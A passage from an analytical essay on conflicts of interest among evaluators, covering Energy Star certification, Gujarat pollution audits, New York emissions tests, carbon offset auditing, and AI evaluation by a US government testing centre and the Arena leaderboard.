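The clearest improvement was in light bulbs. From 2013, EPA required extra tests of compact fluorescent bulbs from factories with poor records, and disqualifications then fell "meaningfully", according to ENERGY STAR. But lighting still accounted for 45 of the 74 models that EPA disqualified in 2023, though it made up only about a ninth of the models tested that year. EPA ended the label for most lamps and light fittings at the end of 2024, saying that lighting in general had become efficient.

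The new system has a conflict of interest too. Certifiers choose which of their own certified models to retest, and the brand owners pay for the tests. A certifier that reports a failure may therefore expose its own mistake and annoy a client. EPA's power to nominate models limits this problem, but a certifier could still judge the results leniently.

Some manufacturers told GAO in 2011 that the cost of outside testing might lead them to participate less. They also objected that EPA did not explain how it set thresholds, and that a company unhappy with a decision could get an independent review only by going to court. Adding outside checkers did not address these complaints, since EPA remained the only body that could set a threshold.

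### Refrigerators built to the threshold

A manufacturer can pass every test honestly and still aim no higher than the label requires. Houde examined the full-size refrigerators on sale in the United States from 2003 to 2011 and found that most models just met either the legal minimum or the Energy Star threshold. Few models did better than the label required, except when EPA had announced a stricter threshold.

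Suppose a refrigerator that just meets the legal minimum uses 600 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, and each cut of 30 kilowatt-hours (5%) costs the manufacturer $12. Shoppers will pay $60 extra for the label, which requires a 20% cut.

| Cut in electricity use | Cost to manufacturer | Extra price | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 15% | $36 | $0 | −$36 |
| 20% | $48 | $60 | $12 |
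| 25% | $60 | $60 | $0 |

The manufacturer cuts energy use by exactly 20%. If each five-point step cost $16 instead of $12, it would make no cut. Going from 20% to 25% would save the owner 30 kilowatt-hours a year, worth $4.50 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would repay the $12 in less than three years. But shoppers who look only for the label will not pay for that step, because the label is the same at 20% and 25%.

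This is different from gaming, since a refrigerator at the threshold does use less electricity. But GAO also noted earlier findings that manufacturers could game the energy test by using a product's computer controls.

The label can also mislead people who compare different types of refrigerator, because the law allows larger models and those with ice makers to use more electricity. Suppose the legal limit is 700 kilowatt-hours for a large refrigerator that uses 560, and 450 for a small one that uses 430. Only the large one gets the label, although it uses 30% more electricity. In Houde's data, labelled refrigerators still used less electricity on average, even though they were slightly larger and more often had ice makers.

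Manufacturers and retailers charged 1% to 6% more for a refrigerator because it had the label. Houde could separate the label's effect from the effects of other features partly because many models lost the label in 2008 without otherwise changing.

### When the label replaces the numbers

American refrigerators also carry a mandatory yellow label, EnergyGuide, which gives the model's yearly electricity use and estimated running cost. Energy Star therefore adds no information about a refrigerator for anyone who reads the yellow label, but it is quicker to use. Houde's earlier study drew on homeowners' purchases at a large retailer to estimate how shoppers use the two labels.

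| Household income | Consider electricity costs | Rely on Energy Star | Ignore both | Value that Energy Star users place on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

The dollar figures are what these shoppers would pay for the label on top of the value of the electricity saved. The shoppers may enjoy buying something green, or assume that a labelled refrigerator is better in other ways. Houde estimated the shares with a statistical model of how purchases varied with prices, labels and local electricity costs, and did not observe what any shopper had read.

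Energy Star helps people who would otherwise ignore energy use, but it can discourage others from looking at the actual costs. In Houde's simulation, consumers would have been better off by a few dollars without it. The simulation holds manufacturers' behaviour fixed, however. This is a serious limitation because so many models sat exactly at the threshold, and some of them would probably have used more electricity without the label.

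More grades would give manufacturers a reason to improve products beyond what the label requires. EPA tried this with a "Most Efficient" designation for the best products in some categories, but many partners told GAO that it would create two classes of Energy Star product and devalue the ordinary label. A second tier also gives manufacturers a second threshold to aim for.

### The attempt to end the programme

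A single public label depends on the government that runs it. In 2025 EPA planned to shut Energy Star down, but its head, Lee Zeldin, reconsidered after business groups, manufacturers and some Republicans resisted, according to Energy Central's *E.P.A. Retreats From Plans to End the Energy Star Program*, a summary of *New York Times* reporting. Stigler argued that industries use regulatory agencies for their own benefit. Manufacturers did benefit from the label they defended, because it let them charge more, but its survival also benefited consumers.

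Officials also considered making manufacturers help pay for the programme. A fee could protect the label from budget cuts, but Houde estimated that consumers would pay almost all of it through higher prices and that society would lose slightly overall. The fee would also make the programme depend for money on the companies whose products it certifies.

Congress instead required EPA to spend at least $33 million on Energy Star in the 2026 financial year. Weeks later, on 3 March 2026, EPA and the Department of Energy agreed to make the department the lead agency. Their *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR Program* (2026) runs for ten years, but it is not binding and either agency can leave with a year's notice. In August the agencies published a plan to complete the transfer by July 2027. A House committee has proposed about the same funding for the 2027 financial year, still through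 EPA, according to ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins*.

The Department of Energy has relevant experience, since it already develops the tests and enforces the legal minimums. Contracting Business' *Department of Energy Takes Control of Energy Star Efficiency Program* (2026) reports that industry groups welcomed the closer alignment, while environmental groups warned of uncertainty. But in June 2026 the department announced a proposal to abolish efficiency requirements for home appliances (*Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates*, 2026). If the legal maximum for energy use disappears, a label that requires 20% less than that maximum needs a new reference point.

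The label has survived, but according to the transition plan, EPA has not worked on updating its thresholds since early 2025. Staff cuts have also slowed the certification of new products. As ordinary products improve, the label will distinguish less and less between them, even if every certifier is honest.

### What public auditors can and cannot force

The covert test is a good argument for public labels. Senator Susan Collins asked for it, and GAO did not need the programme managers' permission to run it. GAO then published the embarrassing results in full. Private labels, such as those for forests, have no equivalent auditor and depend on campaigners and customers to expose their faults.

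But this oversight was slow. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *ENERGY STAR Program Can Strengthen Controls Protecting the Integrity of the Label* (2007) had already concluded that EPA lacked reasonable assurance that self-certification worked. EPA did not plan outside testing until December 2009, while GAO's investigation was under way. The covert test added pressure for a reform that earlier audits had already prompted.

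The inspector general had also criticised EPA in 2007 for having no clear rule about when to revise a threshold. Congress has since protected the programme's budget with a spending requirement, but that requirement sets no deadline for raising thresholds. Rebate programmes that want stricter thresholds must wait for the Department of Energy or write their own standards, because there is no equally well-established label with stricter thresholds to switch to.

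## Pollution auditors and vehicle inspectors: who chooses and pays them

Energy Star product certifiers, forest auditors and most credit rating agencies compete for business from the companies they judge. This makes it hard to tell whether leniency comes from having several evaluators or from letting clients choose and pay them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid, while dozens of audit firms stayed in business. In New York State, customers always chose and paid their vehicle inspectors, but some inspectors had many rivals nearby and others had none.

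### Audits for less than the cost of measuring

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases.

The court had foreseen conflicts of interest. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But the factory chose its auditor, including the replacement after three years.

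*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, then roughly $800. Factories paid 24,000 on average, and both auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

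### The same auditors on different terms

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial. It covered all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to be audited by private firms, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest to hire auditors as before.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. An auditor who invented ten readings would have had an 11% chance of escaping every re-check.

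In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee was still 45,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked some of the factories that had hired their own auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it.

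The auditors had put 73% of the particle readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, a range that contained only 19% of the re-checked readings. The re-checks showed that true emissions were spread widely above and below the limit, so the auditors' cluster did not come from factories cleaning up only as far as the law required. Without the re-checks, the cluster would not have proved fraud, because clusters just below a limit can be real. Refrigerator makers, for example, built models that just met the Energy Star threshold. The auditors also reported fewer very clean factories than the colleges found, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure and document a low one.

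Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the factories falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory the researchers had assigned them than at one that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors.

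### Less pollution from the worst factories

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the new system. For one measure of water pollution, the legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre, but factories whose waste water was not treated further elsewhere averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. On that measure, a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit.

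Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened to close a factory or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 50% over the limit. Accurate audits therefore gave the worst polluters much more to fear than factories slightly over the limit.

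The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. A few factories in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues found evidence that the extreme readings were genuine, including the factories' poor records.

They also tentatively estimated costs of about $1,300 and benefits of about $7,300 per factory. These figures leave out some of the cost of cutting pollution and rely on uncertain values for the harm pollution does.

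### Which change did the work

The researchers introduced random assignment, pooled fees and re-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to have little effect alone. Without re-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories still hired their auditors, the auditors would gain from a reputation for leniency, which would work against the re-checks. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to cover the measurements.

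There is some weaker evidence on individual parts of the new system. The pollution levels auditors reported under it fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. The other factories had no similar jump, which suggests that the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time.

Re-checks may also make audits somewhat more accurate even if factories hire their own auditors. When the colleges began visiting factories in the ordinary system, auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked there became more accurate. Duflo and colleagues consider this evidence tentative. If it is right, a regulator that cannot take over hiring auditors could still improve their reports by checking them.

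The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the re-checks might start colluding with the auditors. Random assignment every year would also be wasteful in work such as financial auditing, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so longer assignments might suit that work better.

### Smog checks in New York

New York requires regular emissions tests for cars, which licensed garages, petrol stations and dealers carry out. The state fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 of these businesses.

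A station can earn more from a satisfied customer than the test fee. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year, and stations with more rivals nearby were more likely to lose the customers they failed. If a returning customer also brings in $2,200 a year of servicing, half of it gross profit, and 42% of customers normally return, failing a car costs the station about $51 in expected profit the next year, nearly five times the $11 fee. A failed car can also bring in repair work, but the owner can have the repairs and retest done elsewhere.

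Each additional station within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised the chance of passing by 0.09 percentage points. The average pass rate was 93%, so this is equivalent to about one in 80 failing cars passing instead. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates continued to rise until a station had five or six rivals.

Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating, without observing any, from pass rates that were higher than a car's make, model, age, mileage and location would predict. They then looked for patterns that cheating would explain better than honest differences between stations.

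One comparison used stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university. These stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. A second comparison was between older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but the computer then lists some of its self-checks as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete checks, and later ones with only one, so erasing the codes worked better on the older cars. Competition from nearby stations raised the pass rates of the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. However, newer cars also fail less often, which leaves less room for leniency under either rule.

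New stations responded about four times as strongly to nearby rivals as established ones did. Because the price was fixed, new stations could not attract customers with a discount. The number of rivals made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

Competition for customers is a likely explanation for these patterns, but Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns do not prove causation. Owners choose where to open stations, and busy neighbourhoods differ from quiet ones in ways the data may not capture.

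They estimated that vehicles would have failed at least 39,000 more tests, an increase of only about 2%, if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles. They suggested that the extra pollution was equivalent to that from a million additional cars, but this assumes that each wrongly passed car pollutes at least 20 times as much as an average one.

Earlier studies of older tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated the share of cars that should have failed but passed fraudulently at 20% to 50%. If fraud was nearly as common in the newer tests, competition from nearby stations accounted for only a small part of it. A station with no rival two blocks away could still lose customers to stations further away, so the study cannot show how strict a true monopoly would be.

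### Carbon credits and the limits of honest auditing

A company can offset its greenhouse gas emissions by buying carbon credits, each of which is supposed to represent a reduction made elsewhere. To earn credits, a project developer might protect a forest or give villagers cleaner stoves. Competing registries, the largest of which is Verra, issue the credits after an auditor approves the project, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

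More than 80% of issued carbon credits might not represent real reductions, according to *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025, *Science*). The exact share is uncertain, partly because researchers may have looked hardest at the kinds of project they most doubted. But they have found large exaggerations in projects as different as forest protection, renewable energy and rice growing.

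In a longer report, Coglianese and Giles examined 95 Verra projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 had validated at least one of these projects. This makes it hard to blame a few rogue firms, but it does not mean that most auditors are usually lenient. If 5% of all projects overstated their benefits and each auditor had validated 20 projects chosen at random, about 64% of auditors would have validated at least one that did.

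According to Energy Connects' *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025), the *Science* article concludes that auditors cannot vouch for a project's credibility when the companies they inspect choose and pay them. But members of the offset industry cite audits as evidence that credits are sound, and those trying to revive the market call independent auditing "essential". According to reddmonitor's *Caveat emptor*, companies in the market responded directly to the article, and Giles and Coglianese published a reply.

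Random assignment and pooled fees would remove the auditor's reason to please the developer, but the number of credits would still depend on what would have happened without the project, which nobody can observe. Suppose a developer claims that loggers would otherwise have cleared 90 hectares of a forest, and they actually clear 10. The developer earns credits for saving 80 hectares. If the loggers would have cleared only 30, the project saved 20 hectares, and three-quarters of the credits represent no saved forest. An honest auditor could measure the forest perfectly and still approve all the credits if the registry's rules allow the developer's forecast.

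A second inspector in Gujarat could take another sample from the same chimney, but a second visit to a forest can't measure how many trees loggers might have felled without the offset project. This partly excuses the auditors, who may have applied a registry's method correctly, but it also weakens the industry's claim that audits make credits reliable. Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025) reviewed the evidence on offsets in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* and found "intractable" problems. They want to phase out most credits, except those for permanently removing carbon dioxide from the air, according to Oxford Smith School's *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (2025).

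Industry leaders launched the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market to set a common quality threshold for competing registries. The council assesses registries and their methods and lets qualifying credits carry its label. The threshold could stop registries from competing by loosening their rules, and it could exclude methods that accept inflated forecasts, but developers can still choose and pay their auditors. Transparency International U.S.'s *Offsetting Accountability* (2025) also argues that oil and gas companies and others with an interest in keeping offsets in use have too much influence over such efforts.

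### Choosing an auditor or drawing one

The three markets all have many evaluators, but they differ in the other arrangements.

| Market | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The factory | The factory, at a negotiated price | Few |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random assignment | A central pool, at a fixed fee | 20% of readings |
| New York emissions tests | The car owner | The car owner, at a fixed price | About one state audit per thousand tests |
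| Carbon credits | The project developer | The project developer | The registry reviews the auditor's report |

Fixing the price did not keep New York's inspectors honest, because stations that could not compete on price had few ways to attract customers other than leniency. Bennett and colleagues warn that low fixed prices may encourage illegal behaviour for this reason. The fee was also fixed in Gujarat, but auditors there could not win a factory's business by being lenient.

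New York also audited its stations, both openly and undercover. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. But stations performed about seven million tests a year, so there was roughly one audit for every thousand tests, while the colleges in Gujarat re-checked one reading in five.

Random assignment prevents factories from seeking out lenient auditors. Suppose one auditor in five will approve anything. A factory that can choose its auditor will find one of these, and having more auditors makes the search easier. If the auditor is assigned at random, the factory has a 20% chance of getting a lenient one, whether there are five auditors or fifty. The public benefits even if the other auditors become no stricter.

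The reform protects against lenient auditors partly by creating a single authority to run the draw and hold the money, but a factory that could corrupt this authority might get a friendly auditor every year. Holding the draw in public and publishing the assignments would make such interference easier to detect.

### The parts that India adopted

Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012, but it needed the High Court's consent and did not introduce the changes until January 2015, and then without the on-site re-checks. In 2019 officials were still reviewing audit reports themselves, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which had supported the experiment. 3ie suggests that the reason may have been a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. The experiment tested the whole package,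 so its results may not apply to the version Gujarat adopted.

Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but kept their existing rules, under which factories certified their own compliance. Unlike Gujarat, neither state had an established group of outside auditors.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors. The rules also bar auditors from judging their own earlier work or taking gifts from the companies they audit. But they leave the size of the fee and the method of payment to later guidelines, so companies may still pay their auditors directly. The rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company responsible for the project) among an auditor's duties, which seems to allow companies to choose auditors for some work.

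If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails. Officials can therefore correct a false audit, but the rule does not guarantee that anyone will re-check it. In March 2026 the ministry appointed the National Productivity Council, a government body, to certify and supervise auditors for five years. The council's website still lists the auditors' application forms as "available soon".

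## One government AI testing centre and one dominant AI leaderboard

Random assignment stops a factory from picking its auditor, but it gives considerable power to whoever runs the draw. AI evaluation already relies heavily on two central bodies. One is a small testing centre in the US Commerce Department, which checks advanced models for the federal government. The other is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by its users' votes. Neither has a legal monopoly. The centre owes its position to its access to unreleased models, and Arena to its popularity.

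### What the American centre tests

The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing, according to NIST (2025), its parent standards institute. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

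The centre examines the capabilities and safety of frontier models (the most capable ones), often before their release. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd praised its public reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which identified significant security weaknesses (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The centre has also compared leading Chinese models with American ones.

Besides testing, the centre's duties in 2025 included guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports. The centre therefore had to both judge and promote American AI, much as Canada's Department of Transport once both ran airports and investigated accidents. The DeepSeek reports are weak evidence of how it handles this conflict, because a harsh verdict on a Chinese rival does not hurt American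 companies.

### Thirty days of voluntary access

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) allows up to 30 days of access before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners". The government also helps select these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

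The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of how well they can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. A model that is dangerous only in other ways, for example because it can provide detailed information about biological viruses, might not be covered. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, is only one of several bodies the lead agencies must consult. The order expressly creates no licence or permit, so a developer may decline to take part.

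A May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final figure is much closer to 14. This suggests that the industry influenced the rules, but it isn't evidence that anyone has influenced a test.

The government has other ways to put pressure on a developer that declines testing. Earlier in 2026, it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Less than two weeks after the order, the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, citing national security, and the company said it would disable them for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Neither action was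 a penalty for refusing a test, but a company that has seen them may not feel entirely free to turn down a voluntary test.

Officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews by 1 August and arranged to brief companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta a few days later. Semafor pointed out that companies not briefed might have to decide whether to take part without having seen the terms. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

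Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that parts might have to stay confidential, but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models.

It is reasonable to hide the classified tests from developers because secrecy makes the tests harder to game, but that is a poor reason to hide the procedure from the public after explaining it to the developers.

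### Silence, and what might explain it

The centre has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 officials hired a director and dismissed him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reports that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and gave no reason. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

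In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, adds that the centre was expected to continue its evaluations internally. Some officials also complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

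Two reports from the autumn concern who supervises the centre's staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from The Information, which cited a White House official. Three senior CAISSI officials were to move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's director of science and technology policy. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

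These stories show that politicians could easily influence the centre, but none documents anyone changing its findings. Critics told the Associated Press they worried that the centre's results could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry, though the story gives no example.

But the pause in publication has already happened. In Laffont and Tirole's model of capture, a company pays its regulator to keep quiet, so a captured centre would withhold reports, but so would a cautious one. Officials were worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and a detailed account of what a model can do might help them do so. Budd's letter suggests a middle course of publishing as much of the research as security allows.

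The centre still publishes guidance. NIST lists new advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person can do. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Other evaluators can use these methods, but they don't show whether the centre treated a particular model fairly.

Moving the staff closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It receives $10 million a year, only about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The White House official gave The Information another reason for the move, saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had kept the centre too far from decisions. Even if both reasons are sound, the centre could lose any money it gained this way if it annoyed the White House.

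The order also divides testing among several agencies, but in Laffont and Martimort's model this protects against capture only if the agencies keep their findings from one another. One official, Cairncross, connects these agencies, since the NSA's director must consult him about which models the order covers and the three officials from CAISSI would report to him.

### A public tester for about five developers

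*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes a case for government testers while analysing a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Private assessors are useful when officials have too many products to check, as with the cloud services that federal agencies buy. But only about five companies develop frontier models. With so few, Khan argues, government testers might start work sooner than a new private market could, and might be harder to capture because the companies would not be paying them. They would also have easier access to the classified information on weapons and cyberattacks that some tests require.

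Khan accepts that the work could grow as companies release more versions of their models, and that a mix of public and private testing might then be reasonable.

Public testers have their own ties to the industry. Nearly everyone who knows how to test a frontier model has worked for a company that builds them, so staff will move between those companies and the public testers. Khan says rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs matter for this reason, and notes that OpenAI's proposal mentions no such rules.

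OpenAI also wants the centre to develop some of its methods with the companies it tests. Suppose a benchmark labels a model dangerous if it completes eight of ten stages of a cyberattack. If developers persuade the centre to require nine, a model that completes eight will pass even if every tester applies the rule honestly. Khan would let companies advise on methods, but the public body would decide the final wording, publish the methods and have them independently validated.

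Under OpenAI's proposal, evaluation before release would eventually be compulsory, but the centre could not block a release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. For example, if the centre had the staff to finish two evaluations a month and five models arrived in the same month, three could be released untested. Congress could therefore weaken the check by cutting the centre's budget, without changing the law.

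According to Khan, a draft House bill implies funding of roughly $100 million a year, ten times the present amount. Anthropic has proposed a stronger regime in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail. That would make a bad result harder to ignore, but it would also give companies more reason to try to influence the testers.

The closest counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, which is also a government body that tests frontier models. The Associated Press's comparison implies that its budget is about $80 million. More money lets an evaluator run more tests and compete for scarce experts, but it does not make the institute independent of its ministers.

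The British institute is useful to Americans as a check mainly because it answers to a different government. If both bodies tested a model and only the British one reported a serious fault, CAISI would be under pressure to explain why it hadn't. This works only if the British institute has access to the same model and is willing to offend an American company, and perhaps an allied government. According to NIST's list, the two have also worked together, which spreads expertise but makes them more likely to miss the same problems.

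### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena's evaluators are members of the public. A user types a question, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site hides the models' names so users cannot favour a well-known brand, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains. The questions also change constantly, which should make the test harder to memorise than a fixed exam.

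Arena cannot just count wins, because some models face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and games. On the scale used for chess ratings, if models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the chance that a user prefers A (leaving ties aside) is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. If A is 100 points ahead of B, and B is 100 points ahead of C, the method predicts that A would beat C about 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly.

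These predictions depend on the assumptions that the recorded contests are a fair sample of how each model performs and that enough of them link all the models together. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million contests held between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers, and found that Arena's practices violated both assumptions.

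### Twenty-seven private entries

Arena let some developers enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how they scored, and publish only the version they liked. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such entries from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Meta's entries all came shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. The smaller company Reka had one private entry, and no academic laboratory had any.

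To test how much a second attempt helps, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap implies that users would prefer the higher-scoring copy 52.4% of the time. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

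The two identical copies' scores each had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, luck typically moves a score by about ten points. The table shows what a developer can then expect from publishing only its best entry. The last two columns show the results if the entries also differ in real quality, typically by ten points.

| Private entries | Identical entries: points from luck | Different entries: points from real quality | Different entries: points from luck |
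|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| 27 | 20 | 14 | 14 |

A bond issuer gains in the same way by asking several agencies for ratings and publishing the highest. AI developers could do this with Arena alone, because its scores are noisy and they could try again and hide the low scores.

Entering a weaker model several times can place it above a stronger one. If ten identical entries each have a true score of 1200, the best of them will score about 1215 on average. A rival with a true score of 1210 that enters once will usually score lower than that. Singh and colleagues showed the same reversal in a simulation.

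The researchers could not see the private entries' scores, so how much Meta or Google gained is unknown. They also give conflicting estimates of the effect, about 100 points for ten entries in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Their proof that picking the highest score inflates the result is sound, but the size of the inflation is much less certain.

Private testing also has legitimate uses. A developer often finishes with several candidates that are each better at different tasks, and users' votes can help it choose. In the table's example with different entries, half of the expected gain reflects users' real preference for the chosen model. Arena could keep this benefit and remove most of the gain from luck by discarding the private votes and scoring the released model only on new ones.

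### Learning what voters like

Private entries also bring in data, because a developer can record the questions users ask its models in contests. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of all Arena data, and Google's received 19.2%. The 83 models whose developers had released their weights (the numbers that make a model work) received 29.7% between them, and another 41 that were fully open-source received 8.9%.

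Arena decides how often each model appears. A Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of a day's contests, while a Reka model took part in at most 3.3%. Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Most of those it dropped without notice were open models. Removing many models weakens the links between the rest, which makes the ranking less reliable.

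Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps by training versions of a model with the same budget but different shares of that data. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from Arena, when trained with no Arena data and 49.9% when trained with 70%. It improved little on other tasks.

This looks like gaming, since the score more than doubled while most other abilities hardly changed. However, ArenaHard is only a stand-in for the live leaderboard, although scores on the two are closely correlated. Some of the improvement may also be real for the people who vote, since a model that learns to write clear, well-organised answers is better for users who like them. It is still a mistake to read the ranking as a measure of general ability, or of safety, which Arena's voters are not asked to judge.

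### What Arena could change

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of their models unusually rarely. They disclosed this, and colleagues from several universities took part. They also acknowledged that Arena had begun as an academic project that demanded much of its organisers' time, and that some of the problems may have built up through small concessions to large developers.

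When the study appeared, Arena's organisers replied that any developer was welcome to submit more models, and that one company's decision to test more often did not make the process unfair to others. This is a reasonable answer if every developer knew about private testing, but Singh and colleagues believe that only some did. Even if all had known, the ranking would still have favoured those that could afford to build and enter the most versions.

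The organisers had already promised tighter rules in April 2025, after it emerged that the highly ranked Llama 4 entry was not the version Meta had released to the public. Arena became a company that year, raised $100 million from investors in May, and later began selling evaluations to customers including AI developers. It therefore faces some of the same pressure as issuer-pays rating agencies, even though unpaid users cast the votes.

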